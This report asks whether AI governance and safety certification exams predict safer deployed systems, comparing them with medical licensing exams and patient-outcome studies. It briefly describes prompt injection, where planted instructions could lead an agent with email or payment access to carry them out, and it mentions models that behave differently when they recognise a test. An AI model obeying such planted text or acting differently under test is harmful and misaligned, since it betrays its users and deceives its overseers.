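# Do certification exams for AI practitioners predict safer deployed systems?

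## What is a certification exam, and what would it mean for one to predict safety?

A certification exam is a test that a professional body, association or company sets to check whether someone has the knowledge and skill for a particular kind of work. People who pass may use a title, which employers and the public take as a sign of competence. Medicine, nursing and engineering have long relied on these exams or on similar compulsory licensing exams. There are now certification exams for AI practitioners, meaning people paid to build, evaluate, deploy, oversee or audit AI systems. Whether passing predicts that a practitioner's systems will do less harm is partly a question about AI and partly an older question about testing. The established professions have already developed most of the vocabulary for discussing testing.

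### Licences, certifications and certificates

A licence is legal permission to practise an occupation. Governments grant it, usually to applicants who have finished a course of education, worked under supervision and passed an exam. Margolis, Lipner and Buckendahl (2025), in *Assessment for Licensing and Certification*, cite an estimate that more than 1,100 American occupations require a licence, including auctioneers and barbers as well as doctors and lawyers. The official purpose is to protect the public from incompetent practitioners. However, medieval guilds set their entry rules largely to control trade, and critics say professions use licensing for much the same purpose today.

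Certification is a voluntary credential that a professional body awards to people who pass an assessment. Holders often have to keep it up through further study or retesting. An American doctor needs a state licence to practise, but may then choose to sit a specialty board's exam and become, for example, a board-certified plastic surgeon. Technology and medical device companies also certify people in using their own products.

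A voluntary certification can become compulsory. Raymond, who writes on job analysis for credentialing exams, points out that state laws often require public school teachers to be certified, and that some states require radiologic technologists to pass an otherwise voluntary test to get a licence. Employers who hire only certified people have a similar effect on a smaller scale.

A certificate of completion shows that a person finished a course, which may have required a test or only attendance. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence's *Understand the Difference Between a Certificate and Certification Program* explains that a certificate test checks whether participants learned what that one course taught, whereas a certification test checks competence that candidates may have gained anywhere, usually over a broader field.

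### Building an exam

A serious exam starts with a practice analysis, a survey of what practitioners do at work. *Two Decades of Entry-Level Nursing Practice* (Williams, 2026) describes the one behind the NCLEX, the licensing exam for American nurses. Nurse educators, supervisors, mentors and new nurses meet for two days and agree on a list of activities, such as inserting a peripheral intravenous line. Nurses in their first year of practice then report how often they perform each activity, how much it matters to patient safety and how much clinical judgment it requires. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing, which runs the exam, repeats the analysis at least every three years and has collected answers from more than 147,000 nurses over two decades.

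Safety enters the exam at this point through the opinions of new nurses, who rate how much an activity matters to safety. The survey doesn't measure how many injuries follow when nurses do the activity badly. Margolis and colleagues stress another weakness of surveys of separate tasks, which is that a list can leave out the reasoning that connects them. They prefer an analysis that starts from the problems practitioners have to solve.

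Exam developers use the survey results to write a blueprint, which sets the exam's topics and the weight of each. The NCLEX blueprint has eight categories, and every question must belong to one of them.

Practitioners and teachers in the field then write questions to fit. Most credentialing exams rely on multiple-choice questions, which can cover many topics in a few hours and cost little to score. A recall question only requires candidates to recognise a memorised fact or definition. A scenario question describes a realistic case and asks for a judgment. Exam makers increasingly favour scenario questions because professionals can look up facts at work. In a performance exam, the candidate does the task or a simulation of it, such as a cardiologist carrying out a procedure on a mannequin in a mock catheterisation laboratory.

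Exam makers try out new questions before counting them towards anyone's result, to check how hard each one is and whether stronger candidates get it right more often than weaker ones. The choice of people for the trial matters. In *Gulino v. Board of Education*, a lawsuit that began in 1996 over a certification exam for New York teachers, the court found against the exam partly because its maker had tried the questions on college students instead of working teachers. The maker had also skipped the analysis of teaching tasks and set the pass mark without defining minimum competence.

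The pass mark is the score that separates passing from failing, and exam makers most often set it by the modified Angoff method. A panel of experts pictures a minimally qualified candidate, someone who only just deserves to pass. For each question, every panellist estimates what proportion of such candidates would answer correctly. Suppose that three panellists judge a three-question exam:

| Panellist | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Sum |
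|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.90 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.65 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.85 |

The panel's pass mark is the average of the three sums, 1.85 out of 3, or about 62 per cent. A candidate would need two correct answers to pass here, and 62 on a 100-question exam with the same average estimates. In some versions, the panellists then see how many candidates would fail at that mark and may revise their estimates.

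These estimates are hard to make. Experts who qualified long ago tend to forget what a beginner knows and may expect too much, while others don't realise how thoroughly candidates prepare and expect too little. Established practitioners may also favour a high mark because it keeps competitors out, and teachers whose courses depend on their pass rates may favour a low one. Even a well-placed mark will let through some people whose competence falls just short of it, and retakes let through more. Most importantly, the mark is based on experts' judgment of adequate competence, and the panel does not check whether people who scored 61 went on to cause more harm than people who scored 63.

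### What counts as evidence

Testing specialists call an exam valid for a given purpose to the extent that evidence supports using its scores for that purpose. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* (Archer, Lynn and colleagues, 2016) sorts the research on licensing exams into five kinds of evidence. Two concern whether candidates and markers respond to the test as intended, and whether its parts are consistent with one another and give repeatable results. The other three bear directly on safety.

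Content evidence shows that the questions represent the job. It comes from the practice analysis and the blueprint, and most credentialing exams rely on it. ETS's *Validity for Licensing Tests*, a guide to a family of American teaching exams, quotes the testing profession's standards: credentialing exams are "not intended to predict individual performance in a specific job". According to the standards, there is also a practical reason to rely on content evidence, because performance data rarely exist for people who did not get the credential.

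Evidence from relations to other variables compares exam scores with something outside the exam, and its strength depends on what that something is. *Establishing the Validity of Licensing Examination Scores* discusses a set of subject tests whose scores accounted for 68 per cent of the variation in scores on a medical licensing exam. This is limited evidence because the subject tests and the exam came out of the same development process and covered overlapping content, and people who do well on one test tend to do well on others. A link between scores and complaints, errors or deaths would be much stronger evidence, but it is much harder to obtain.

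Evidence about consequences covers the effects of having the exam. Patients might get better care, but candidates might neglect whatever the exam leaves out, and the profession might lose good practitioners who fail or never apply. An exam could have excellent content and a strong relation to later performance and still do little good as a requirement.

The purpose of these exams also limits what they can predict. A test of minimum competence sorts people into two groups, so its makers care most about precision near the pass mark and have no particular need to tell a good candidate from an excellent one. Margolis and colleagues say that test makers do not design licensing and certification scores to forecast success at work or to distinguish between applicants who already qualify. Margolis and Lipner both work for organisations that run medical exams, which makes the admission somewhat more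 credible.

An exam can have predictive validity, meaning that its results predict a later outcome outside the exam, even if nobody designed it for that purpose. The same chapter collects many medical studies in which higher scores go with better care. But a careful exam blueprint can't establish predictive validity, which has to be tested by following people into practice.

### Four different claims

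People who say that an exam "works" may mean that certified people do better than uncertified people. Researchers test this by comparing the two groups in practice, but nobody assigns people to the groups. Careful or ambitious practitioners may be more likely to take a voluntary exam, and good employers may be more likely to pay for it. Researchers call a difference that comes from who takes or passes the exam, rather than from the exam itself, a selection effect.

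Another claim is that people who score higher on the exam perform better than people who score lower. Testing this avoids comparing exam takers with people who never tried, but requires individual scores, which certifying bodies may keep private. The claim could be false even if certified people do better as a group, because everyone above the pass mark might perform about equally well.

A stricter claim is that the exam adds to what is already known about a person. An employer usually knows a candidate's degree, references and work history. If the score only duplicates this information, it may correlate well with performance and still be of no use to the employer.

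Regulators care about whether requiring the exam makes the service safer. Comparing individuals can't settle this, because the rule affects everyone, including the people it excludes, and takes up candidates' time with preparation. Better evidence comes from comparing services before and after a requirement, or places with and without one, while allowing for whatever else changed.

Either of these claims can be true without the other. Suppose conscientious engineers choose to take a voluntary exam and have fewer accidents than their colleagues. A government then makes the exam compulsory, the other engineers cram for two weeks and pass, and the accident rate stays the same. Certification predicted fewer accidents while it was voluntary, but requiring it didn't prevent any. Now suppose that preparing for a compulsory exam teaches everyone a vital precaution. Accidents fall across the profession,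 but among those who pass, scores don't predict who will have an accident.

### Reading the numbers

Studies of exams report their results in a few standard forms that are easy to misread. A relative difference, for example, does not show how much harm was avoided unless the underlying rate is also given. If certified staff on a hospital ward make 1 serious error per 1,000 patients and uncertified staff make 2, the relative difference is 50 per cent and the absolute difference is 1 error per 1,000 patients. If the rates were 100 and 200 per 1,000, the relative difference would still be 50 per cent, but the absolute difference would be 100 errors per 1,000 patients.

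Many studies report an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't. If 10 of 100 patients in one group suffer an error, the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. If 20 of 100 do in another group, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The odds ratio is 0.11 divided by 0.25, or about 0.44, although the first group's risk is half the second's. The odds ratio is close to the ratio of risks when events are rare, but the gap grows as they become more common. One study that Margolis and colleagues cite found that patients of doctors who scored in the top quarter on an internal medicine exam had 17 per cent higher odds of receiving diabetes care that met guidelines than patients of doctors who scored in the bottom quarter. If, for illustration, half of the bottom-quarter doctors' patients received such care, 17 per cent higher odds would mean that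 about 54 per cent of the top-quarter doctors' patients did, a difference of four percentage points.

Range restriction is the weakening of a measured correlation when researchers can observe only the people who passed. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a value near −1 here means that errors fall steadily as scores rise. If six candidates score 30, 40, 50, 70, 80 and 90, and would make 10, 9, 7, 4, 5 and 3 errors a year if they all practised, the correlation between score and errors is −0.96. With a pass mark of 60, only the last three practise, and the correlation among them is −0.50, even though the exam is the same. This problem has no fully satisfactory solution for compulsory licences, because the people who fail never practise and nobody can learn how they would have done. Under voluntary certification, researchers can observe uncertified people at work, but the selection effects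 described above apply.

### What "a safer deployed system" means

A deployed AI system is a model in real use, together with the software around it and the people and procedures that control it. One system is safer than another if it causes less harm for the same amount of use in comparable conditions, with severe harms counting more than slight ones. A safety outcome measures this as a count or rate of actual harm or error, such as injuries, wrongful decisions or security breaches. Better documentation or a higher score on a laboratory test may help reduce harm, but neither is a safety outcome.

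Even measures of real outcomes can be flawed. Margolis and colleagues report an objection from the validity theorist Michael Kane, who argues that correlating exam scores with another measure only creates the need to justify that measure. Disciplinary actions against doctors, for instance, reflect what regulators noticed and chose to punish. Incident counts for AI systems depend on someone spotting and reporting the incidents, so a well-trained team that looks harder may record more incidents while causing fewer.

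An exam tests one practitioner, but a deployed system is usually the work of many people and often has several safeguards, so that one person's mistake causes harm only if the other safeguards fail too. An AI credential would therefore predict safety only if systems whose teams hold it, or score higher on its exam, caused measurably less harm than otherwise similar systems whose teams do not.

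## What do today's AI safety and governance exams test?

Most of the exams open to AI practitioners in late 2026 come from associations that already certified people in related fields. IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, runs the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional exam (AIGP). ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, runs Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA), Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) and Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR). The Cloud Security Alliance, which writes security standards for cloud computing, sells the Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) credential, which it developed with Northeastern University. Cloud and AI companies, including AWS and OpenAI, also award credentials.

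### The credentials

The AIGP dates from April 2024. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) describes 100 multiple-choice questions, some tied to case studies, and advises at least 30 hours of preparation. Fifteen of the questions don't count towards the result, according to IAPP's web page *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional*. The exam has no prerequisites, as the course seller Training Camp notes. Holders keep the title by earning 20 credits of continuing education and paying either $250 every two years or IAPP's annual subscription.

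ISACA aims its AI exams at people who already hold a credential. AAIA candidates need ISACA's auditing certification, CISA, or an accounting or audit qualification plus work in IT auditing, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*. AAISM is for holders of CISM or CISSP, two established security certifications, as ISACA announced when it launched the exam. AAIR opened in April 2026, and candidates need experience in IT risk or advisory work plus one of 25 earlier certifications (ISACA's *New AAIR credential equips IT risk professionals* lists eleven of them). ISACA explains that it requires this background because AAIR leaves out basic IT risk and assumes candidates know it.

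The Cloud Security Alliance launched its Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) programme in October 2025. Candidates have 120 minutes to answer 60 multiple-choice questions in an open-book, unproctored exam (Theimer, 2025, *Introducing TAISE*). The alliance sells the exam only with a ten-module course, for $795 including two attempts. Six questions come from each module (Cloud Security Alliance, *Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE) Certificate*). Theimer calls TAISE a certification programme, but because the exam follows one course module by module, it is closer to a certificate of completion with a test at the end.

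AWS, Amazon's cloud business, already certifies technical staff. In September 2026 it opened a trial version of a new exam, AWS Certified AI Business Strategist, for managers, salespeople and consultants who decide where their organisations should use AI. The exam is supervised, and its questions are based on business scenarios.

OpenAI (2025) began with AI Foundations, a course inside ChatGPT in which learners practise tasks and get feedback from the model. A full OpenAI Certification also requires further courses and a hands-on project. Since September 2026, the company's training site, OpenAI Academy, has also awarded badges to people who score at least 80 per cent on a course assessment (Blake, *OpenAI Academy Adds Four Role-Based Learning Paths*, 2026). The courses are for office workers, developers, leaders, educators and students (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Academy Marks Two Years,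 Launches Community Trainer Program*, 2026). They teach people to use AI at work rather than to judge whether a system is safe to deploy, so the table below leaves them out.

| Credential | Format | Length | Prerequisites | Pass mark | Renewal | Does someone watch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIGP | 100 multiple-choice questions, 85 scored | 2 h 45 min | None | 300 on a scale of 100–500 | 20 education credits and a fee | Yes, at a test centre or by webcam |
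| AAIA, AAISM, AAIR | 90 multiple-choice questions each | 2 h 30 min | An earlier professional credential | 450 on a scale of 200–800 | 10 hours of AI education a year (AAIA, AAIR) | Yes, at a test centre or by webcam |
| TAISE | 60 multiple-choice questions, open-book | 2 h | None, but the price includes a course | 80 per cent | None stated | No |
| AWS AI Business Strategist | Scenario-based questions | Not in the launch post | None; AWS suggests six months' experience | Not in the launch post | Not in the launch post | Yes |

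Some of the ISACA details come from companies that sell preparation courses. Training Camp's *The Advanced in AI Audit Certification Explained* and *The Advanced in AI Security Management Certification Explained* list the length and pass mark of the exams they cover, and Open Exam Prep's site lists them for AAIR. The AAIR renewal rule comes from Trainocate, another course seller.

### Promises and blueprints

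According to IAPP's web page, the AIGP credential shows that a person can "ensure safety and trust in the development and deployment of ethical AI". The study guide contains a smaller claim, that the holder has a fundamental understanding of AI governance and knows the best practices. But its last page also describes holders as able to deploy AI in a way that ensures safety.

The blueprint supports the smaller claim. It has four domains: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, governing development, and governing deployment and use. Five of its thirteen objectives begin with the word "Understand", including all four in the domain on law. The six objectives on development and deployment are closer to the work itself, such as testing data, monitoring a released system and deciding whether to deploy at all. A candidate who knows all this has a good overview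 of the job. To ensure that a system is safe, they would also need access to it, authority over it and colleagues who act on their findings, which an exam can't provide.

ISACA's blueprints look more like job descriptions. *What is covered on the AAIA exam?* lists 23 tasks, 21 of which begin with "Evaluate", such as evaluating the design and effectiveness of AI controls, vendors, and how the organisation handles incidents. *What is covered on the AAISM exam?* includes designing a security architecture and taking an incident from containment to recovery. These are the right things to want from an auditor or a security manager, but a multiple-choice exam can only test whether candidates recognise the best of four descriptions of containment, not whether they can contain an incident. A study of predictive validity would have to test whether candidates who recognise good answers also produce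 good work.

ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIR exam?* assigns 37 per cent of the exam to governance and frameworks and 42 per cent to running a risk programme, though the latter includes threat scenarios and incident response. The remaining 21 per cent covers the life cycle of the AI systems themselves, from design and training to testing and retirement. The AAIA exam gives more weight to the systems, with 46 per cent for AI operations, which covers testing, supervision and vulnerabilities.

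Overall pass marks further weaken the link between promise and content, because candidates can make up for ignorance of one topic with knowledge of another. IAPP's *Certification FAQs* list no minimum score for any section, and ISACA's (2025) candidate guide, written for its older exams, counts correct answers regardless of domain. TAISE has a pass mark of 80 per cent, so a candidate can get 12 of its 60 questions wrong. Two of its ten modules, "Introduction to AI Security and Safety" and "Cloud and AI Security", have six questions each. Unless the Cloud Security Alliance applies a minimum that it doesn't mention, someone could miss every question in both modules and still become a Trusted AI Safety Expert.

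"Safety" has a narrower meaning in these credentials than in much AI research. The outlines focus on how an organisation that buys or builds AI can avoid bias, privacy breaches, security incidents and legal trouble. No heading in the AIGP, ISACA or TAISE outlines deals with models that could help someone make a weapon, models that behave differently when they recognise a test, or agents that act for hours without human approval, though individual questions may touch on these topics. An employer hiring people to work on these problems would learn little from any of these credentials.

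### Law, vocabulary and judgment

IAPP's study guide has three sample questions, on what makes an AI system explainable, the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, and which metrics to track once a model is in use. A candidate can answer the first by memorising that "explainable" means understandable to people, without ever having explained a system to anyone. The third is closer to practice, because a team that never checks for data drift (new inputs gradually becoming less like the training data) will miss a common cause of failure.

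ISACA publishes 29 more questions in three quizzes: the *Free AAIA Practice Quiz* (twelve), the *Free AAISM Practice Quiz* (twelve) and the *Free AAIR Practice Quiz* (five). It describes the quizzes as equal in difficulty to the real exams.

By a rough sorting, at least 17 of the 32 questions test vocabulary and technique, that is, what a term means or what a method does. One AAIR question, for instance, depends on whether putting data from several sources into the same format counts as data cleansing or data normalisation. (ISACA's answer is normalisation.) About five test knowledge of law or privacy duties, such as which type of assessment examines effects on fundamental rights. The remaining eight to ten ask which organisational measure should take priority. Another reader might sort a few questions differently, but vocabulary and technique would still be the largest group.

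In 24 of ISACA's 29 questions, the candidate must choose the best, first, main or most effective option, often from four sensible ones. These choices require judgment, but the questions seldom supply the facts needed to make them. One AAIA question asks for the best course of action when an AI risk exceeds acceptable levels but remains unavoidable. The options are to modify the system, return to manual work, hand the system to a third party, or monitor the risk. ISACA's answer is to monitor it. It acknowledges in its explanation that returning to manual work would make sense if the threat were severe and nothing else could reduce it, but the question doesn't state how severe the risk is or who would be hurt. A thoughtful safety engineer would ask about that before choosing, but in the exam has to guess which general rule the question writer had in mind.

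Only two of the 32 questions describe a workplace, and both come from the AAISM quiz. In one, a company buys a customer service chatbot from a vendor, and the candidate picks the most important contract term, which is a clear assignment of accountability. In the other, a hospital adopts an AI tool to help diagnose rare diseases, and the candidate picks the best evidence that someone has verified the security requirements. ISACA's answer is building in the legal requirements for sensitive data from the start. The question doesn't cover whether the tool diagnoses correctly, which is reasonable for a security exam, though accuracy would probably matter most to a patient.

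Some answers may also become outdated quickly. An AAIR question asks for the most significant risk of a prompt injection attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in the text that a model reads. ISACA's answer is biased decision making, and its explanation adds that the attack can make a model reveal confidential information. An AI agent with access to a company's email or payments could also carry out the planted instructions, but none of the four options covers that.

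These samples are few and may make the exams look worse than they are. Training Camp estimates that about 30 per cent of the AIGP uses scenarios, but none of IAPP's three samples does. AWS describes its new exam as entirely scenario-based. In its example, a vendor proposes a $2 million AI deployment and the candidate has to decide whether the investment is sound, premature or missing something. This may well test judgment better than a question about definitions, but the judgment is mostly commercial, since the largest of the exam's four domains is strategy and business value, and only one covers governance and responsible AI.

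### The evidence that issuers publish

As the nursing example showed, a practice analysis can be published with its sample size and ratings for each task. Less is public about the AI credentials. IAPP (2025) says in its candidate handbook that its exam boards turn feedback from large surveys of qualified professionals into a list of topics, and that they revise 10 to 15 per cent of the exam each year. The handbook gives no figures from the surveys. In an earlier AIGP handbook, IAPP (2024) credits the advisory board of its AI Governance Center with helping to draw up the list, so it is unclear how much of the first version came from a survey. The most recent update, in February 2026, added some examples and laws passed since the EU's AI Act, and inserted the word "system" in places.

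ISACA says the AAIR content is based on extensive research and was validated by experts and industry leaders, but it doesn't link to the research. OpenAI said in 2025 that the testing company ETS and two other partners would help its courses meet high standards of "psychometric rigor", but its announcement contained no results.

None of these handbooks, outlines and announcements includes a reliability figure, which would show how consistently an exam ranks the same people if they sat an equivalent version. Without one, outsiders cannot estimate how many candidates near the pass mark are wrongly passed or failed. IAPP says it sets its pass mark by trying out the exam, analysing the results statistically and having a board of experts review each question to decide how many correct answers a candidate should need. This resembles the Angoff method. IAPP does not mention checking the mark against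 later harm.

Accreditation gives employers some outside assurance that an issuer runs its exams properly, but not that certified people run safer systems. The ANSI National Accreditation Board checks certifying bodies against ISO/IEC 17024, an international standard for organisations that certify people. IAPP's handbook lists four accredited privacy credentials and states that the AIGP is not accredited, although IAPP says the AIGP follows the same procedures. ISACA's 2025 guide lists accreditation for four older certifications but for none of its AI exams.

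The issuers' documents also contain no study that follows certification holders into their jobs and counts incidents, errors or complaints. Outside researchers may have started one, but they have had little time, since the AIGP is less than three years old and AAIR less than one. They would also need the issuer's help, because scores and questions are confidential. IAPP also makes every candidate agree not to contribute to a competing certification for three years after the exam. This protects IAPP's business but discourages experienced people in a young field from helping to build a better test.

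### Who asks for these credentials

Demand for these certifications is easier to find in the issuers' marketing than in anyone's rules. Sims, in *ISACA launches Advanced in AI Risk certification for practitioners*, reports the association's case for AAIR, which rests on a 2026 poll of people who work in audit, security, risk and related fields. Of those polled, 59 per cent didn't know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 20 per cent didn't know who would be accountable if one caused harm. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, called this a governance and skills problem. The governance explanation looks stronger, because an organisation can stop a system quickly if it has built a way to stop it and named someone to decide. Certifying employees doesn't put either in place, though a certified employee might push for both.

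In its launch post, AWS cites a figure from Randstad, a recruitment company, that workers with AI credentials are promoted 3.5 times faster than their peers. This is probably a selection effect, and promotion is not a safety outcome. OpenAI names Walmart, John Deere and Accenture among the employers piloting its course. They are using it to train their staff, which is different from requiring it of job applicants. Training Camp notes that the AIGP is not on the US Defense Department's list of accepted qualifications for cyber jobs.

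The European Union's AI Act comes closest to giving organisations a legal reason to test staff. Article 4, as adopted in 2024, requires companies that provide or deploy AI systems to take measures to ensure, as best they can, that their staff have a sufficient level of "AI literacy", taking into account the staff's experience and training and the setting in which they use the system. Article 26 requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

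Neither article mentions an exam. The European Commission has told companies that they don't need a certificate to comply with Article 4 and can keep their own training records. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed replacing the Article 4 duty on companies with a task for governments to encourage AI literacy, and postponing the duties for high-risk systems. A company's current duties therefore depend on the latest consolidated text and its dates of application, which may differ from the 2024 wording.

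An AI credential could still be part of a company's evidence that its staff are competent. It fits Article 4 better than Article 26, because a broad multiple-choice exam roughly covers general literacy. For Article 26, the person overseeing a hiring tool needs to know how that tool fails and have the power to overrule it.

No issuer names a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models) that requires its credential for safety roles. Issuers would have good reason to advertise such a requirement, so this is weak evidence that the labs don't have one. OpenAI's own certification is for people who use AI in ordinary jobs, and the company doesn't present it as a qualification for its safety staff.

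## Do doctors with higher exam scores have safer patients?

Doctors with higher exam scores have modestly safer patients on average. Medicine has better evidence on this than any other profession, partly because American hospitals bill a public insurer, Medicare, for most of their older patients. The billing records identify the doctor and show whether the patient died or was readmitted, so researchers with access to exam scores can match them to patient outcomes. These studies compare practising doctors with higher and lower scores, so they can't show whether the exam helps make doctors better or only identifies those who already are.

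### Deaths in hospital

The largest of the studies on deaths concerns hospitalists, doctors who look after patients during a hospital stay. In *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024) sorted 6,898 hospitalists who had finished training between 2016 and 2018 into quarters by their score on the certification exam of the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM), the specialty board for adult medicine. They then tracked outcomes for these doctors' Medicare patients in 455,120 hospital stays between 2017 and 2019. Half of the patients were 79 or older.

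Of all patients, 3.5 per cent died within seven days of admission. The death rate was 8.0 per cent lower for patients of top-quarter doctors than for patients of bottom-quarter doctors, or about 2.8 fewer deaths per 1,000 stays. The 95 per cent confidence interval (the range of values that fit the data reasonably well) runs from 3.1 to 13.0 per cent, or roughly one to five fewer deaths per 1,000. About 5.6 per cent of patients were back in hospital within a week of going home, and this rate was also lower for patients of top-quarter doctors, by 9.3 per cent, or about five fewer readmissions per 1,000.

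Within 30 days, 8.8 per cent of patients had died, and the death rate was 3.5 per cent lower among patients of higher-scoring doctors. That is about three fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, much the same as in the first week. The simplest reading is that the gap opens early and stays open, while later deaths from other causes make it a smaller share of all deaths. The confidence interval at 30 days is wide, though, and would also fit a gap that had nearly closed. Scores had no link with 30-day readmissions or length of stay. Top-quarter doctors called in specialists 2.4 per cent more often, about one extra consultation in every 40 stays, which is too little to explain much of the difference in deaths.

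Gray and colleagues compared doctors within the same hospital and adjusted for the patients' characteristics, the doctor's years of experience and the calendar year. If high scorers tend to get jobs at hospitals with better intensive care, a nationwide comparison would credit them with lives that the nurses and equipment saved. Comparing doctors within a hospital removes most of the hospital's influence. The results could still be biased if a hospital steers its sickest patients to particular doctors, because billing records describe illness only roughly.

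Since 2022, doctors have been able to keep their ABIM certification through the Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment (LKA), which replaces a long exam every ten years with up to 30 open-book questions a quarter. Doctors learn at once whether each answer was right, and they pass or fail after five years. ABIM's *Higher Scores on the LKA Associated with Reduced Post-Hospitalization Death and Readmissions* (2025) describes a later study that compared the first-year scores of more than 4,000 hospitalists with the outcomes of more than 260,000 Medicare stays. Patients of top-quarter doctors had an 8 per cent lower death rate in the first seven days, a difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays, and 5 per cent fewer readmissions within seven days, a difference of 3.1 per 1,000. This study also compared doctors in the same hospital.

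A difference of 4.1 deaths per 1,000 stays means that 244 patients with bottom-quarter doctors would have, on average, one more death than 244 similar patients with top-quarter doctors. This is an association, so coaching a bottom-quarter doctor to a top-quarter score wouldn't necessarily save one patient in 244. ABIM compares the difference to advances in managing conditions such as cardiovascular disease, but a hospital can give a new drug to every patient who needs it, whereas only a quarter of doctors can be in the top quarter.

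The 8 per cent difference matches the earlier study, but the absolute difference is larger because more patients died. If 4.1 deaths per 1,000 patients is 8 per cent, the death rate was about 51 per 1,000, against 35 in the earlier study. The pandemic probably explains the higher rate, since the hospital stays took place in the two years before each doctor joined the assessment in 2022 or 2023.

That timing also means that the study isn't a forecast, because the researchers knew how the patients had fared before any doctor answered a question. It does rule out the possibility that preparing for the assessment improved the care. The doctors already had whatever connects the scores with the deaths when they treated the patients. The result also shows that an open-book test can separate stronger doctors from weaker ones.

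### A licensing exam taken years earlier

Doctors take licensing exams earlier in their training than voluntary board exams. Those who trained abroad must pass Step 2 CK, a multiple-choice exam of clinical knowledge, as part of the certification they need to enter American practice. In *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care*, Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) studied 2,525 of these doctors in Pennsylvania, who were in charge of 60,958 hospital stays for heart attack or heart failure between 2003 and 2009.

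Each extra point on the exam was associated with 0.2 per cent lower mortality in hospital, after adjustment for severity of illness and characteristics of the doctor and hospital. The standard deviation of scores was about 20 points, so in a typical bell-shaped distribution about two thirds of doctors would score within 20 points of the average. A 20-point higher score was associated with about 4 per cent lower patient mortality.

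This scale lets us compare the American studies. If scores follow a bell curve, the average top-quarter doctor scores about 2.5 standard deviations above the average bottom-quarter doctor, so a 4 per cent reduction per standard deviation comes to about 10 per cent between the quarters. That is close to the 8 per cent among new hospitalists. The two studies involved different exams, doctors and decades, so their agreement makes a small but real link more believable. More recently, *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality* (Abulela, Jurich and colleagues, 2025) also reported a link in Pennsylvania hospitals, with 6 per cent lower odds of death per standard deviation.

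Norcini and colleagues concluded that their result supports using the exam to screen candidates for a licence, but the support is only indirect because everyone in the study had already passed. This restricted range of scores probably makes the measured link weaker than the true one, but extending the trend to the patients of candidates who failed is a guess.

### Missed diagnoses

Whether a very sick 79-year-old survives a week in hospital depends on many things besides the doctor. *Association Between Primary Care Physician Diagnostic Knowledge And Death, Hospitalisation* (Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring the doctor's own contribution. It studied ordinary clinic visits at which a doctor could easily miss something serious. New dizziness, for example, is usually harmless but can be the first sign of a stroke. ABIM's *Strong Link Between Diagnostic Knowledge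 and Avoiding Death* lists the 13 conditions the researchers used, including pneumonia, appendicitis, sepsis and heart failure.

The doctors were 1,410 general internists who first certified in 2000 and took ABIM's recertification exam between 2008 and 2011. The researchers split them into thirds by their scores on only the diagnosis questions, which make up more than half of the exam. They followed 42,407 Medicare patients for 90 days after 48,632 visits to these doctors.

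| Outcome within 90 days | Average per 1,000 visits | Top third against bottom third, per 1,000 visits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 7 | 2.9 fewer | 0.7 to 5.0 fewer |
| Hospital stay for a related condition | 11 | 4.1 fewer | 1.2 to 6.9 fewer |
| Emergency visit for a related condition | 14 | 4.9 fewer | 1.6 to 8.1 fewer |

These differences are large in relative terms. An average of 7 deaths and a gap of 2.9 would fit rates of about 5.5 in the top third and 8.5 in the bottom third, or roughly a third fewer deaths in the top group. ABIM has published two sets of percentages for the study. Its press release gives a 30 per cent lower risk of death and about 40 per cent for hospital stays and emergency visits. An ABIM flyer gives 35 per cent for death, 31 per cent for hospital stays and 30 per cent for emergency visits. Only the flyer's figures fit the absolute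 numbers.

The absolute difference in deaths is one for every 345 visits. That estimate rests on only about 340 deaths (7 per 1,000 over 48,632 visits), and its confidence interval runs from one death in 200 visits to one in about 1,400. The study's strength is that it matched the exam questions to the outcome. Diagnostic knowledge should matter most when a patient comes in with a vague symptom that could be a stroke, and the study found a link there. The doctors also had years of practice, so the link isn't confined to beginners.

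In the newest of these studies, *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance*, Vandergrift, Landon and Weng (2026) counted 25 tests and treatments that rarely help patients, such as screening men over 75 for prostate cancer. The study covered 898,365 patients of 7,089 internists. Of the patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter, 28.6 per cent received at least one of these services, against 31.0 per cent of those whose doctors scored in the bottom quarter. This is again a relative difference of about 8 per cent, but because low-value care is common, it affects about one patient in 40. Unnecessary tests can lead to harmful treatment, but the study didn't track whether they did, so its result isn't a safety outcome.

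### Supervisors' ratings

The 2024 study of hospitalists also tested whether the exam adds anything to what an employer already knows. American training programmes regularly rate each trainee doctor on scales called milestones, which run from novice to expert and cover knowledge, patient care, communication and professionalism. The raters have watched the trainee work for years, while the exam takes a day.

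Gray and colleagues found no link between the final milestone ratings and any patient outcome they measured. Patients of highly rated doctors had a 2.7 per cent higher seven-day death rate than patients of doctors with low ratings, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even the rating for medical knowledge, which the exam is also meant to measure, was not linked to patient outcomes. Gray, the lead author, says in ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths* (2024) that a good standardised exam can give more meaningful feedback than evaluators' subjective judgments.

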